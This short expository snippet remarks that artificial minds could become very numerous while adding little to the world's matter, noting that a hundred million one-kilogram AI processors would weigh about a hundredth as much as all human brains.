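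Artificial minds could become very numerous without making up much more of the world's matter. A hundred million AI processors weighing a kilogram each would together have about a hundredth the mass of all human brains.
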